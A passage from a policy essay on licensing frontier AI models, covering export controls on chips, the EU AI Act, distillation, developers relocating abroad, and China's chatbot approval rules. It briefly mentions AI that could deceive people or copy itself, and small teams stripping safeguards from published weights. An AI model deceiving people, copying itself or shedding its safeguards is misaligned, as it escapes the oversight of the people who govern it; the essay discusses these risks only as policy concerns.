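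The June 2026 requirement probably caused more disruption than a release licence would. Businesses in allied countries had built the two models into their work and lost them without warning. A release licence applies before a model goes on sale, when nobody depends on it. Developers would know the rules in advance and could prepare, for example by verifying customers' identities if required.

The choice of target makes the episode even harder to interpret. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, argues that the United States now has a licensing regime that it does not want to admit to. If so, the regime had no published criteria. Anthropic objected that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would halt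 nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Under a general licence, officials would have to set a standard for resistance to bypasses before judging any model, and a very strict standard would cause the same problem for every applicant.

The order also ended too soon to test the slower kinds of leakage. A customer can change models in an afternoon, but 18 days is not long enough for a company to move its laboratories abroad or for a government to build an alternative to American AI.

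## Reaching foreign developers through markets and chips

The first premise of the argument against a national licence is that such a licence binds only the developers a state can reach. American officials cannot inspect Moonshot's offices in Beijing, but they can keep the company from selling to American customers and stop suppliers from providing the chips it needs.

### When one market's rules spread

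Companies often follow a foreign market's rules so that they can sell there, and many then find it cheapest to follow the same rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect after the seat of the European Union, whose rules on privacy and chemicals have spread in this way. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she gives five conditions for it:

1. The market is so large that companies would rather comply than leave.
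2. Its regulators have the expertise and legal powers to enforce the rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them meets the others too.
4. The rules govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and not something that can, such as capital.
5. Companies cannot cheaply make a separate version for each market.

The American and European markets are large enough to meet the first condition, at least for companies that sell access to their models. A company that gives its weights away has less to lose. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had paid Chinese developers nothing. Britain and the United States already have government laboratories that can test frontier models, so the second condition could be met. An American licence would easily meet the third. It would also meet the fourth if it applied to every model on sale in the country,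 because a developer that moved abroad would still need permission to sell to Americans.

Whether AI meets the fifth condition depends on whether the rule covers training or release. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere, so a rule about training affects customers in every country. A rule about release is much easier to confine to one market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and Meta's licence for Llama 4 (2025) withholds some of the models from companies based in the EU. If American officials refused a release licence to a foreign model, its developer could sell it elsewhere. Market access is therefore better at spreading safety requirements for training than at keeping a model out of circulation.

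### The EU AI Act and foreign providers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its recitals list direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. A Chinese developer that offers its weights to Europeans therefore has duties under the Act even if it charges nothing. A provider outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU to keep documents and deal with the authorities.

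The Act does not require approval before release. It sets lighter duties for developers of most general-purpose models and heavier ones for developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of most open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork and from appointing a representative, but these exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk.

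Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. For OpenAI, with annualised revenue above $40 billion, the largest fine would be more than $1 billion. A Chinese developer with no staff or property in Europe could ignore a fine unless it wanted to do business there later. A withdrawal order could end its European sales but would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

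Some developers try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe. The Chinese company Tencent, for example, published its video model HunyuanVideo under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The licence does not prevent Europeans from downloading the files. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there takes on the provider's duties. Regulators then have a company to enforce against, but it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

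### Italy and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to use market access as leverage over DeepSeek in January 2025, just after the company released its R1 model. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected and where they kept it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. Some people could still reach the website after the order, and R1's weights remained available for download.

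OpenAI had reacted differently to a similar order in 2023. It blocked Italian users, added privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data, and returned about four weeks later. DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 and restored them in April after revising its privacy policy. Italy's competition authority also had more success than the Garante. It closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that the chatbot could give false answers. A Chinese developer will evidently change a hosted service to keep its users, at least when the changes are easy to make.

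The Garante was concerned about personal data going to China, which happens only when people use DeepSeek's own service. An Italian company that runs R1 on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek, so the downloadable weights did not undermine the order's purpose, though they would undermine an order meant to keep a dangerous capability from criminals.

Market access gives a state some influence over a company that sells access to its models as well as publishing the weights, as Moonshot does. A government could forbid those sales until the company let outsiders test each model before publication. Moonshot would then have to weigh its income from that country against the cost of testing and the risk of a refusal. But it could still earn money elsewhere and publish the weights, which people in the country that banned its sales could download.

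### Why frontier training needs so many chips

A developer can do without American customers more easily than without chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would take about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand would take about a month if they could exchange results quickly enough to work as one machine. A frontier developer therefore needs fast memory and networks as well as thousands of chips.

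Few companies make leading chips or the machines needed to produce them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, notes that the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Its controls also cover many chips made abroad, because they depend on American designs, software or tools. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs American permission to sell such chips to a Chinese AI company. This gives Washington influence over foreign developers that most countries lack; Italy, for example, could not credibly threaten to cut off DeepSeek's chips.

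### The November 2026 rule

The original controls had a large gap because, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent the same one in a data centre in Malaysia.

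The Commerce Department largely closed this gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, and the foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. Officials decide applications case by case. Online shops and social media companies may still use the chips to choose what to recommend to users.

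Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company can use roughly 760 of them without triggering the rule. This restricts frontier training much more than everyday use. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations on those chips would take about a year, by which time frontier models would have advanced, but the same chips could run around ten copies of Kimi K3 if each copy needs 64.

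Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot divide a large training run among small sites. An operator that acquired its chips for another purpose needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Commerce also requires a licence for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. It may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

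The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's export control on model weights, even as Washington tightened its control on the hardware used to train models.

### Evidence that chip controls delay developers

According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

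If a chip shortage made a developer release models less often, its average lag would grow even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. If a developer's newest model is two months behind at release and falls another month behind each month, its average lag is five months if it releases a model every six months and eight months if it releases one every twelve. A rival could release a better open-weight model in the meantime, so the lag of the best available open-weight model would grow less unless the shortage affected every Chinese developer.

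By the earlier calculation, a hold gains its own length or the lag, whichever is shorter. If chip controls lengthened the lag from five months to eight, a twelve-month hold would gain eight months instead of five, but a three-month hold would still gain three. Chip controls would therefore help a licensing authority only if it wanted to hold models back for more than five months. They would also reduce the harm a hold does to American companies, because foreign competitors would take longer to catch up.

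Moonshot's estimate is a forecast, and a company that dislikes the controls may exaggerate their harm. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule and new barriers to distillation were already delaying Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. But the rule was then a week old, and operators already serving Chinese companies still had nearly three months to apply for a licence. The barriers to distillation or ordinary engineering problems are more likely to have caused the delay.

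Older evidence suggests that the chip shortage matters. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite leading Chinese AI founders who think the shortage leaves China about two years behind the United States. That gap is much longer than the lag on public benchmarks, perhaps because the founders were thinking of computing power rather than test scores.

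### Smuggled and rented chips

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using such chips in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, by ChinaTechNews (2026), treats both as breaches of American export rules. Obtaining the servers without a licence would be a breach, but using the chips in Thailand may have been legal. Commerce's longstanding advice allowed remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's new claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". The November rule covers this kind of remote access.

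According to Stan's *White House* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the July accusation. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026).

Some people take Kimi K3 as proof that chip controls have failed. If Kratsios is right, the controls failed to keep American chips from Moonshot, but K3 does not show that a Chinese company can build such a model without those chips. If he is wrong, K3 is much better evidence that Chinese companies don't need them.

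### Chinese chips

Smuggling would matter less if Chinese companies could make enough good chips themselves. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia is growing faster. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many. Together, these figures imply that Chinese output is about 0.25% of American output, so the two sources' estimates differ widely.

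Both estimates come from Anthropic, where Chhabra was head of national security, and the company benefits if its Chinese competitors lack chips. But both put China far behind, and there is some reason to believe them because advanced chips are hard to make without ASML's best machines. China's advantage is electricity. By Chhabra's figures, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Cheap power allows Chinese companies to use less efficient chips, but they still need a great many of them.

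Anthropic also cites a study's projection that the United States will have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens its controls. Under the formula in the earlier discussion of independent training, that advantage gives a lead of about two years if the computation needed for a given performance falls threefold each year, and about one year if it falls tenfold. This range is consistent with the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. Measured lags are much shorter, which Anthropic attributes to loopholes in the controls and to distillation.

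### Measures against distillation

The leading American developers have tried to keep Chinese companies from learning from their models' answers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. By November 2026 American companies had begun to clamp down aggressively on methods their Chinese rivals had long used, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

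These measures depend on knowing who the customer is. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that kept switching its means of access to avoid detection. A company can hide its identity by using accounts in other people's names or going through resellers. A request for help with a program also looks much the same whether the customer wants to use the program or train a model on it. The International Center for Law & Economics, which thinks policymakers overrate chip restrictions, favors paying more attention to these points of access, including cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools.

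Truth on the Market reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of using sanctions and the Entity List against distillation that amounts to theft. A listing might not stop distillation, because the dispute over Claude Fable 5 left it unclear whether access to a hosted model counts as an export. Financial sanctions could be stronger, because they can forbid Americans to do any business with a sanctioned company.

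Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Klaassen (2026) objects in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. This inconsistency may make it harder to win other governments' support. But a copied capability can be just as dangerous whether or not the copying was fair, so the practical case for blocking distillation remains.

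### Khawam's chokepoints

Joe Khawam, who works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute and spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the steps where many users depend on a few suppliers. FDD (2025), a publication of the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge about models as chokepoints.

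Khawam's principle favours controls on what a developer needs before it has a finished model. Applied to the measures discussed here, it gives roughly this picture:

| Point of control | What a government can deny | What weakens the control |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The machines for making advanced chips | Chinese machines, or sales by allied countries |
| Chips | New supplies | Smuggling, and chips already delivered |
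| Overseas data centres | Continued use of rented chips | Hidden ownership, or centres that use other chips |
| Closed models | Answers for distillation | False accounts and resellers |
| Published weights | Very little | Every existing copy |

A government can cut off access to rented chips after a developer has started using them, because the operator can end a customer's access within minutes. A company that has bought a chip, by contrast, can use it for years. The November rule therefore closes a gap and also gives the United States continuing leverage over any Chinese developer that still depends on overseas data centres.

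All these controls act on developers, so they don't directly stop a criminal who downloads a finished model. They can only affect how good the next downloadable model is and when it appears.

### Denial and conditional supply

A government can use access to chips to slow a foreign developer or to change how it behaves, and the two aims conflict. Under the November rule, Commerce looks at where a data centre's customers have their headquarters and how much computing power they use. Testing its models thoroughly would not qualify a Chinese developer for more chips, so the rule gives it no reason to follow American safety standards.

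Supplying computing power on conditions would give foreign developers a reason to follow safety rules. The United States could let a Chinese developer rent a large cluster abroad if the developer allowed outside testing of each model and agreed not to publish the weights of any that failed. The developer will accept if the extra computing power is worth more to it than the cost of following the rules. If Washington denies the developer chips regardless of what it does, the developer can save that cost by ignoring the rules.

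This arrangement would come close to extending an American licence to China. Commerce could probably try it without changing the rule, since it decides applications case by case and export licences often carry conditions. Conditions on chip sales to China also have a precedent. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A later president could make safety tests a condition of sale.

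If a developer broke its promise and published a dangerous model, the United States could end the developer's access to the cluster but could not recall the weights. The threat of losing access would matter to a company that planned to train many more models, but much less to one about to run out of money.

The main objections to chip controls are also reasons to expect V to fall. One objection is that developers can train good models with less computation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' resources, but points to better algorithms and to DeepSeek's success with limited hardware. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computation for experiments. Both are partly right. A developer that loses half its chips can reach the same capability once training becomes twice as efficient.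 Efficiency doubles in about eight months if the computation needed falls threefold each year, and in under four if it falls tenfold. Denying developers chips therefore delays any particular capability without preventing it.

Another objection is that denying China chips encourages it to make its own. Anthropic answers that Beijing's large subsidies began years before the controls, so China would probably pursue self-sufficiency anyway. But the controls guarantee customers for Huawei. Cheung and Wang add that open-weight models help Chinese chipmakers by giving them something to optimise their chips for. If Huawei could supply enough good chips, an American offer would give Washington little leverage.

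Beijing can also raise C. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. The regulators might object even more to a contract that let American inspectors examine a Chinese company's training runs. Supplying chips on that condition would then require some agreement between the two governments.

Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. A lead may well give China a reason to negotiate, but only if Washington is willing to give some of it up, since every chip it supplies as a reward helps a Chinese developer catch up. Tightening controls to lengthen the lead, as Anthropic proposes, makes an offer of chips more valuable to China but harder to justify at home.

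Denying China chips might also make the problem of downloadable models worse. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to the chip shortage. A company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can publish its weights and let others run the model on their own machines. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* notes that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and argues that controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI. Anthropic thought in May that Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models closed, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights two months later. If more chips made selling access more profitable than giving weights away, Chinese companies might publish fewer of their strongest models, although those models would probably be stronger.

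## Whether developers would move abroad to avoid a licence

The fifth premise of the argument against a national licence is that covered developers will lose business to foreign competitors or move abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development into countries with minimal oversight. Regulatory arbitrage, also called jurisdiction shopping, means arranging a business so that a more lenient country's rules apply to it. A company can do this without moving its headquarters.

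### Four ways to avoid a national rule

A developer could relocate the company, train its models abroad, release them first or only in other countries, or give the regulated work to a foreign subsidiary. The table shows what an American licence would still cover if the developer made only one of these moves.

| Move | Training licence | Release licence |
|---|---|---|
| Relocating the company | Covers training in American data centres | Covers sales to Americans |
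| Training abroad | Covers it only if the law follows American companies overseas | Covers the model once it goes on sale in the United States |
| Releasing first or only abroad | Covers the training | Covers it only if the law follows American companies overseas |
| Using a foreign subsidiary | Covers training abroad only if the law treats the subsidiary as part of its parent | Covers the subsidiary's sales to Americans |

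A law that covered American companies' overseas operations would close some of these gaps, but it would also give them a reason to move their legal homes abroad. Congress has faced this problem in tax law, where since 2004 a company that makes this move has generally still counted as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent and it does little business in the new country. A licensing law could use a similar test.

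*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests applying the rules to whatever models people in a country can use. People are unlikely to emigrate for the sake of a different model, and developers want to sell to them. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some people read parts of the Act as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding regulation by relocating.

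This approach works much better for closed models than for open-weight ones. A developer of closed models that left the United States would still need a release licence to sell to Americans. It would gain only the freedom to sell sooner elsewhere and to use its models internally without American supervision. If it instead trained abroad and published the weights there, it would be out of reach of both licences, as Moonshot is.

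### What ties a frontier developer to a country

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes frontier development as requiring a lot of computation, energy, capital and specialised expertise, which is why only a handful of companies do it. Some of these resources are much easier to move abroad than others.

Data centres are probably what ties developers most strongly to a country. One that draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs tens of billions of dollars and needs a grid connection that can take years to get. The United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, by an estimate Hedlin cites, so a developer leaving the country would have few places to go. But developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies and can send code and training data abroad over a network, so researchers in San Francisco can run a training job in Abu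 Dhabi. A training licence that covered only American data centres would therefore be easier to avoid than the cost of the buildings suggests.

Researchers can move more easily than data centres, but a developer that relocated would need most of them to agree to go. OpenAI and Anthropic already have offices in Zurich, so they could expand abroad gradually. Access to capital is a weaker reason to stay, because American investors can own shares in foreign companies. Access to customers is a strong reason to stay if the licence applies to sales.

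Moving abroad would make it harder for OpenAI to get classified government work, but that alone would not keep it in the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies, including OpenAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each, and $200 million is about 0.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

Foreign governments could loosen these ties by paying for data centres or supplying cheap power. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners, including the Emirati company G42, announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. If more such sites are built, developers will be able to train abroad without building their own. The United States would still have some control, because advanced chips need an American export licence to go to the Emirates, and officials could require anyone training on them to follow American rules.

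### Carbon prices and industrial relocation

Economists have studied a similar fear about climate policy. Since 2005 the EU's Emissions Trading System has required power stations and heavy industry to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Critics expected companies to shift production to countries with no carbon price. Economists measure this effect with the leakage rate, which is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction at home.

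*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) compared 261 multinationals subject to the system with 861 others between 2007 and 2014. Multinationals should find it easiest to shift production because they already operate in several countries. If the regulated companies were doing so, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen relative to its share of the other companies' emissions. The study found no such shift and ruled out a leakage rate above 14%, meaning that for every 100 tonnes the regulated companies cut in Europe, they added at most 14 elsewhere.

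The study looks only at shifts within a company, and carbon prices were modest in those years. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) found more leakage in what French manufacturers bought. After the system began, the non-EU share of their imports of regulated products, such as steel and cement, rose from 29.7% to 34%. Compared with imports of unregulated products, the effect became significant only from 2013, as the policy grew stricter. This leakage can happen when customers change suppliers, even if no factory moves, much as an American company might switch to Kimi K3.

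Coster and colleagues also simulated a carbon price of €100 a tonne, which alone cut the emissions from producing French companies' inputs by 0.42%. Adding an equal charge on imports increased the cut to 3.07%. A release licence resembles the combined policy because it also covers foreign models, but it cannot stop people from downloading weights the way customs officers can stop a shipment of steel.

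*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of these systems around the world. Predictive models gave an average leakage rate of 27%, with estimates from −8% to 90%. Studies of actual outcomes found no significant average effect on international trade or on shifts within companies. They found a significant effect on investment, but this result rests on only four studies. Some of those found a stronger effect in industries that can relocate easily and in those that need less capital.

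Companies thus seem more likely to build their next plant abroad than to move an existing one. This is less reassuring for AI than for steel, because a steelworks can run for decades, while a frontier developer needs new chips every few years and has to decide again where to put them. A strict training licence could therefore move much of the industry abroad within one or two generations of chips, even if nobody closed a data centre.

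The carbon studies are not very reassuring, for two more reasons. A carbon price makes production somewhat more expensive, but a licensing authority can forbid a model altogether, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to leave. Leakage may also do more damage. When 14% of a cut in emissions leaks, the other 86% still helps the climate. But if one developer in seven leaves and publishes a dangerous model, licensing the other six may do little to prevent misuse, although it would still make accidents less likely.

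### Offshore cryptocurrency exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade assets such as Bitcoin, are much easier to move than steelworks. Binance, the largest, began in China in 2017. Molly White, a writer who follows the industry, describes how it moved to Japan, then to Malta after Japanese regulators warned it in 2018 about operating without a licence. In 2020 Malta announced that Binance had no licence there either, and the company has since claimed to have no headquarters. According to a commissioner at the CFTC, an American financial regulator, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that the headquarters was wherever he was.

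Many of its competitors chose similar places. CoinGecko's *Where are the Top 30 Crypto Exchanges Incorporated?* counts 21 of the 30 in offshore financial centres. Six are in Seychelles, whose financial regulator says it is not responsible for licensing or supervising them. The count shows that an exchange needs little from the country where it is incorporated. It does not show that strict laws drove exchanges offshore, since low taxes also attract them.

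The United States eventually punished Binance even though it had moved. In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers and opened a separate American exchange for them. But it secretly kept its most valuable American customers, and its staff helped some of them open new accounts through offshore entities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* puts the company's profit from American users at more than $1.6 billion between August 2017 and October 2022. In November 2023 Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and Zhao pleaded guilty and resigned. The penalty was about 2.7 times the profit, but it came six years after the company started, a delay that would be far too long if a developer had released a dangerous AI model.

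Researchers disagree about how much the cryptocurrency business as a whole responds to regulation. In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach (2021) studied dozens of new rules, enforcement actions and court decisions in six jurisdictions, including China, the EU and the United States, and found almost no effect on how much people traded on exchanges there. In a 2020 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Dog that Didn't Bark*, they argue that if traders don't leave when switching is so easy, people in less mobile businesses are even less likely to. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect, and they measured where people trade rather than where companies set up.

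A study of new ventures found more movement. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that many initial coin offerings, in which a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens, fell under American securities law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) compared eight regions between 2014 and 2021. It found that after the warning Europe had about 14 more offerings a month than its earlier level and the worldwide boom would predict. The paper does not claim that the warning caused this, and Switzerland, Malta and Estonia were courting such ventures at the time. Still, the result fits the carbon studies, in that new projects were more mobile than established ones.

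A company that trains frontier models needs expensive equipment and electricity, like a steelworks, but it can serve customers from anywhere with a good internet connection, like an exchange. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models is much closer to an exchange, as is a small team that removes the safeguards from published weights, since the team needs only a few rented chips.

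Even computing hardware can move quickly when the alternative is to shut down. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners shipped their machines abroad, and within months the United States and Kazakhstan became leading mining centres. A frontier AI cluster would be harder to move, because its chips depend on fast networks to work together and need elaborate cooling. A permanent ban might still cause much more relocation than a carbon price or a three-month hold.

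### What AI companies have done

AI companies have threatened to leave, withheld products and relocated, but only relocation takes development out of a regulator's territory. OpenAI dropped its best-known threat after two days. In May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman accused the EU of over-regulating AI and warned that ChatGPT might leave. He then wrote that the company had "no plans to leave" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023). The EU adopted its AI Act the next year, and OpenAI still sells its models there. A company loses almost nothing by threatening to leave and may win a milder law, so the threat is poor evidence of what it would do.

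Meta went further, telling Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* explains that the dispute was about privacy law and the use of Facebook and Instagram data for training, and that Meta still offered Europeans its text-only Llama 3.1 models. Meta gave up some European users of one kind of model but did not move anything out of Europe. Giving up those users is much easier for an American company than giving up its home market. A licensing authority might even count such a withdrawal as a success, at least if the model is closed.

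Butterfly Effect, the parent company of the start-up Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. It laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus makes an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. It relied mainly on other companies' models, so it had no large training clusters to leave behind. The law firm O'Melveny says some Chinese technology companies move abroad to cope with conflicting Chinese and American restrictions, so Manus is not an example of a company leaving to avoid a safety licence.

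Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal on 8 January, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that officials called the two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal. O’Melveny notes that the order named the Manus "project" rather than any legal entity, apparently so that the company's registration in Singapore would not matter.

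Meta complied, although its purchase had closed four months earlier. By June it had shut Manus out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By September the founders were running Manus independently again, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its future ownership as unsettled and says the Chinese company Tencent may become its largest shareholder. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the case has discouraged other Chinese founders from using Singapore to reach foreign investors.

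Beijing succeeded largely because it had power over the founders and because Meta had reasons to avoid a fight with China. The American government could not ordinarily stop a company's executives from emigrating, but it could make it hard for them to take their models. Sending unpublished weights to a data centre abroad is an export even if the company owns the data centre, so the Commerce Department could require a licence by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. The legal doubts about whether using a hosted model is an export would not apply. It would be much harder to stop researchers from resigning, moving abroad and training a new model there.

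## China's approval rules and the prospect of matching controls

An American licence cannot directly bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, but the Chinese government can. Its reversal of the Manus deal showed how much power it has over Chinese AI companies. It already requires approval for chatbots that the Chinese public uses, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on the most capable models. Chinese companies have still continued to publish model weights.

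### Approval for chatbots in China

China's main rule on general-purpose AI is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in July 2023. According to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the first draft was a makeshift effort to assert control over what language models write. Article 2 of the final text applies the rules to services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies that develop or use a model without offering it to that public.

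Under Article 17, a company must assess the security of its service and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers practically any general chatbot. The Measures call the process a filing, but it works much like a release licence, because officials test the model with questions as well as reading the application, and the company cannot open the service to the public until they accept it. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

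The tests mainly concern content. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids, among other things, inciting subversion or ethnic hatred. A February 2024 technical standard explains how to test for this. The developer puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Of the 31 risks the standard lists, eight concern political and other forbidden content, nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern business misconduct or violations of personal rights.

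The same standard advises developers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But these dangers are not among the 31 risks, and it sets no pass mark for them, so a model could meet every numerical requirement and still be very good at breaking into a hospital's network. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, also from 2024, covers catastrophic risks more fully, but companies do not have to follow it.

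Publishing weights on a foreign website is not a service to the Chinese public, so the Measures do not cover it. Most of the leading open-weight developers also run chatbots in China, and Webster notes that their models have some political restrictions built into the weights. Users abroad can remove these restrictions with further training, and the restrictions do not prevent the models from being used for hacking.

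### The debate over open weights

Chinese officials began discussing tighter rules before Kimi K3 came out. FDD (2026) describes meetings between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export controls on both closed and open-weight models. Weaker models would need only a simple licence, while the government would monitor and control stronger ones much more closely. Cheung and Wang report that officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

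On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness". Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, thinks observers who took this as settling the matter read too much into one line. Xi next spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, before the era of large language models. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that the Chinese term for "open source" is vague enough for the government to drop open models without breaking Xi's promise.

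Beijing has good reasons to keep the models open. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, win goodwill, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. A manager at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, said the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because people there would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service. A company that gives away its weights can still sell access. Sharma writes that Moonshot's revenue from selling access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3.

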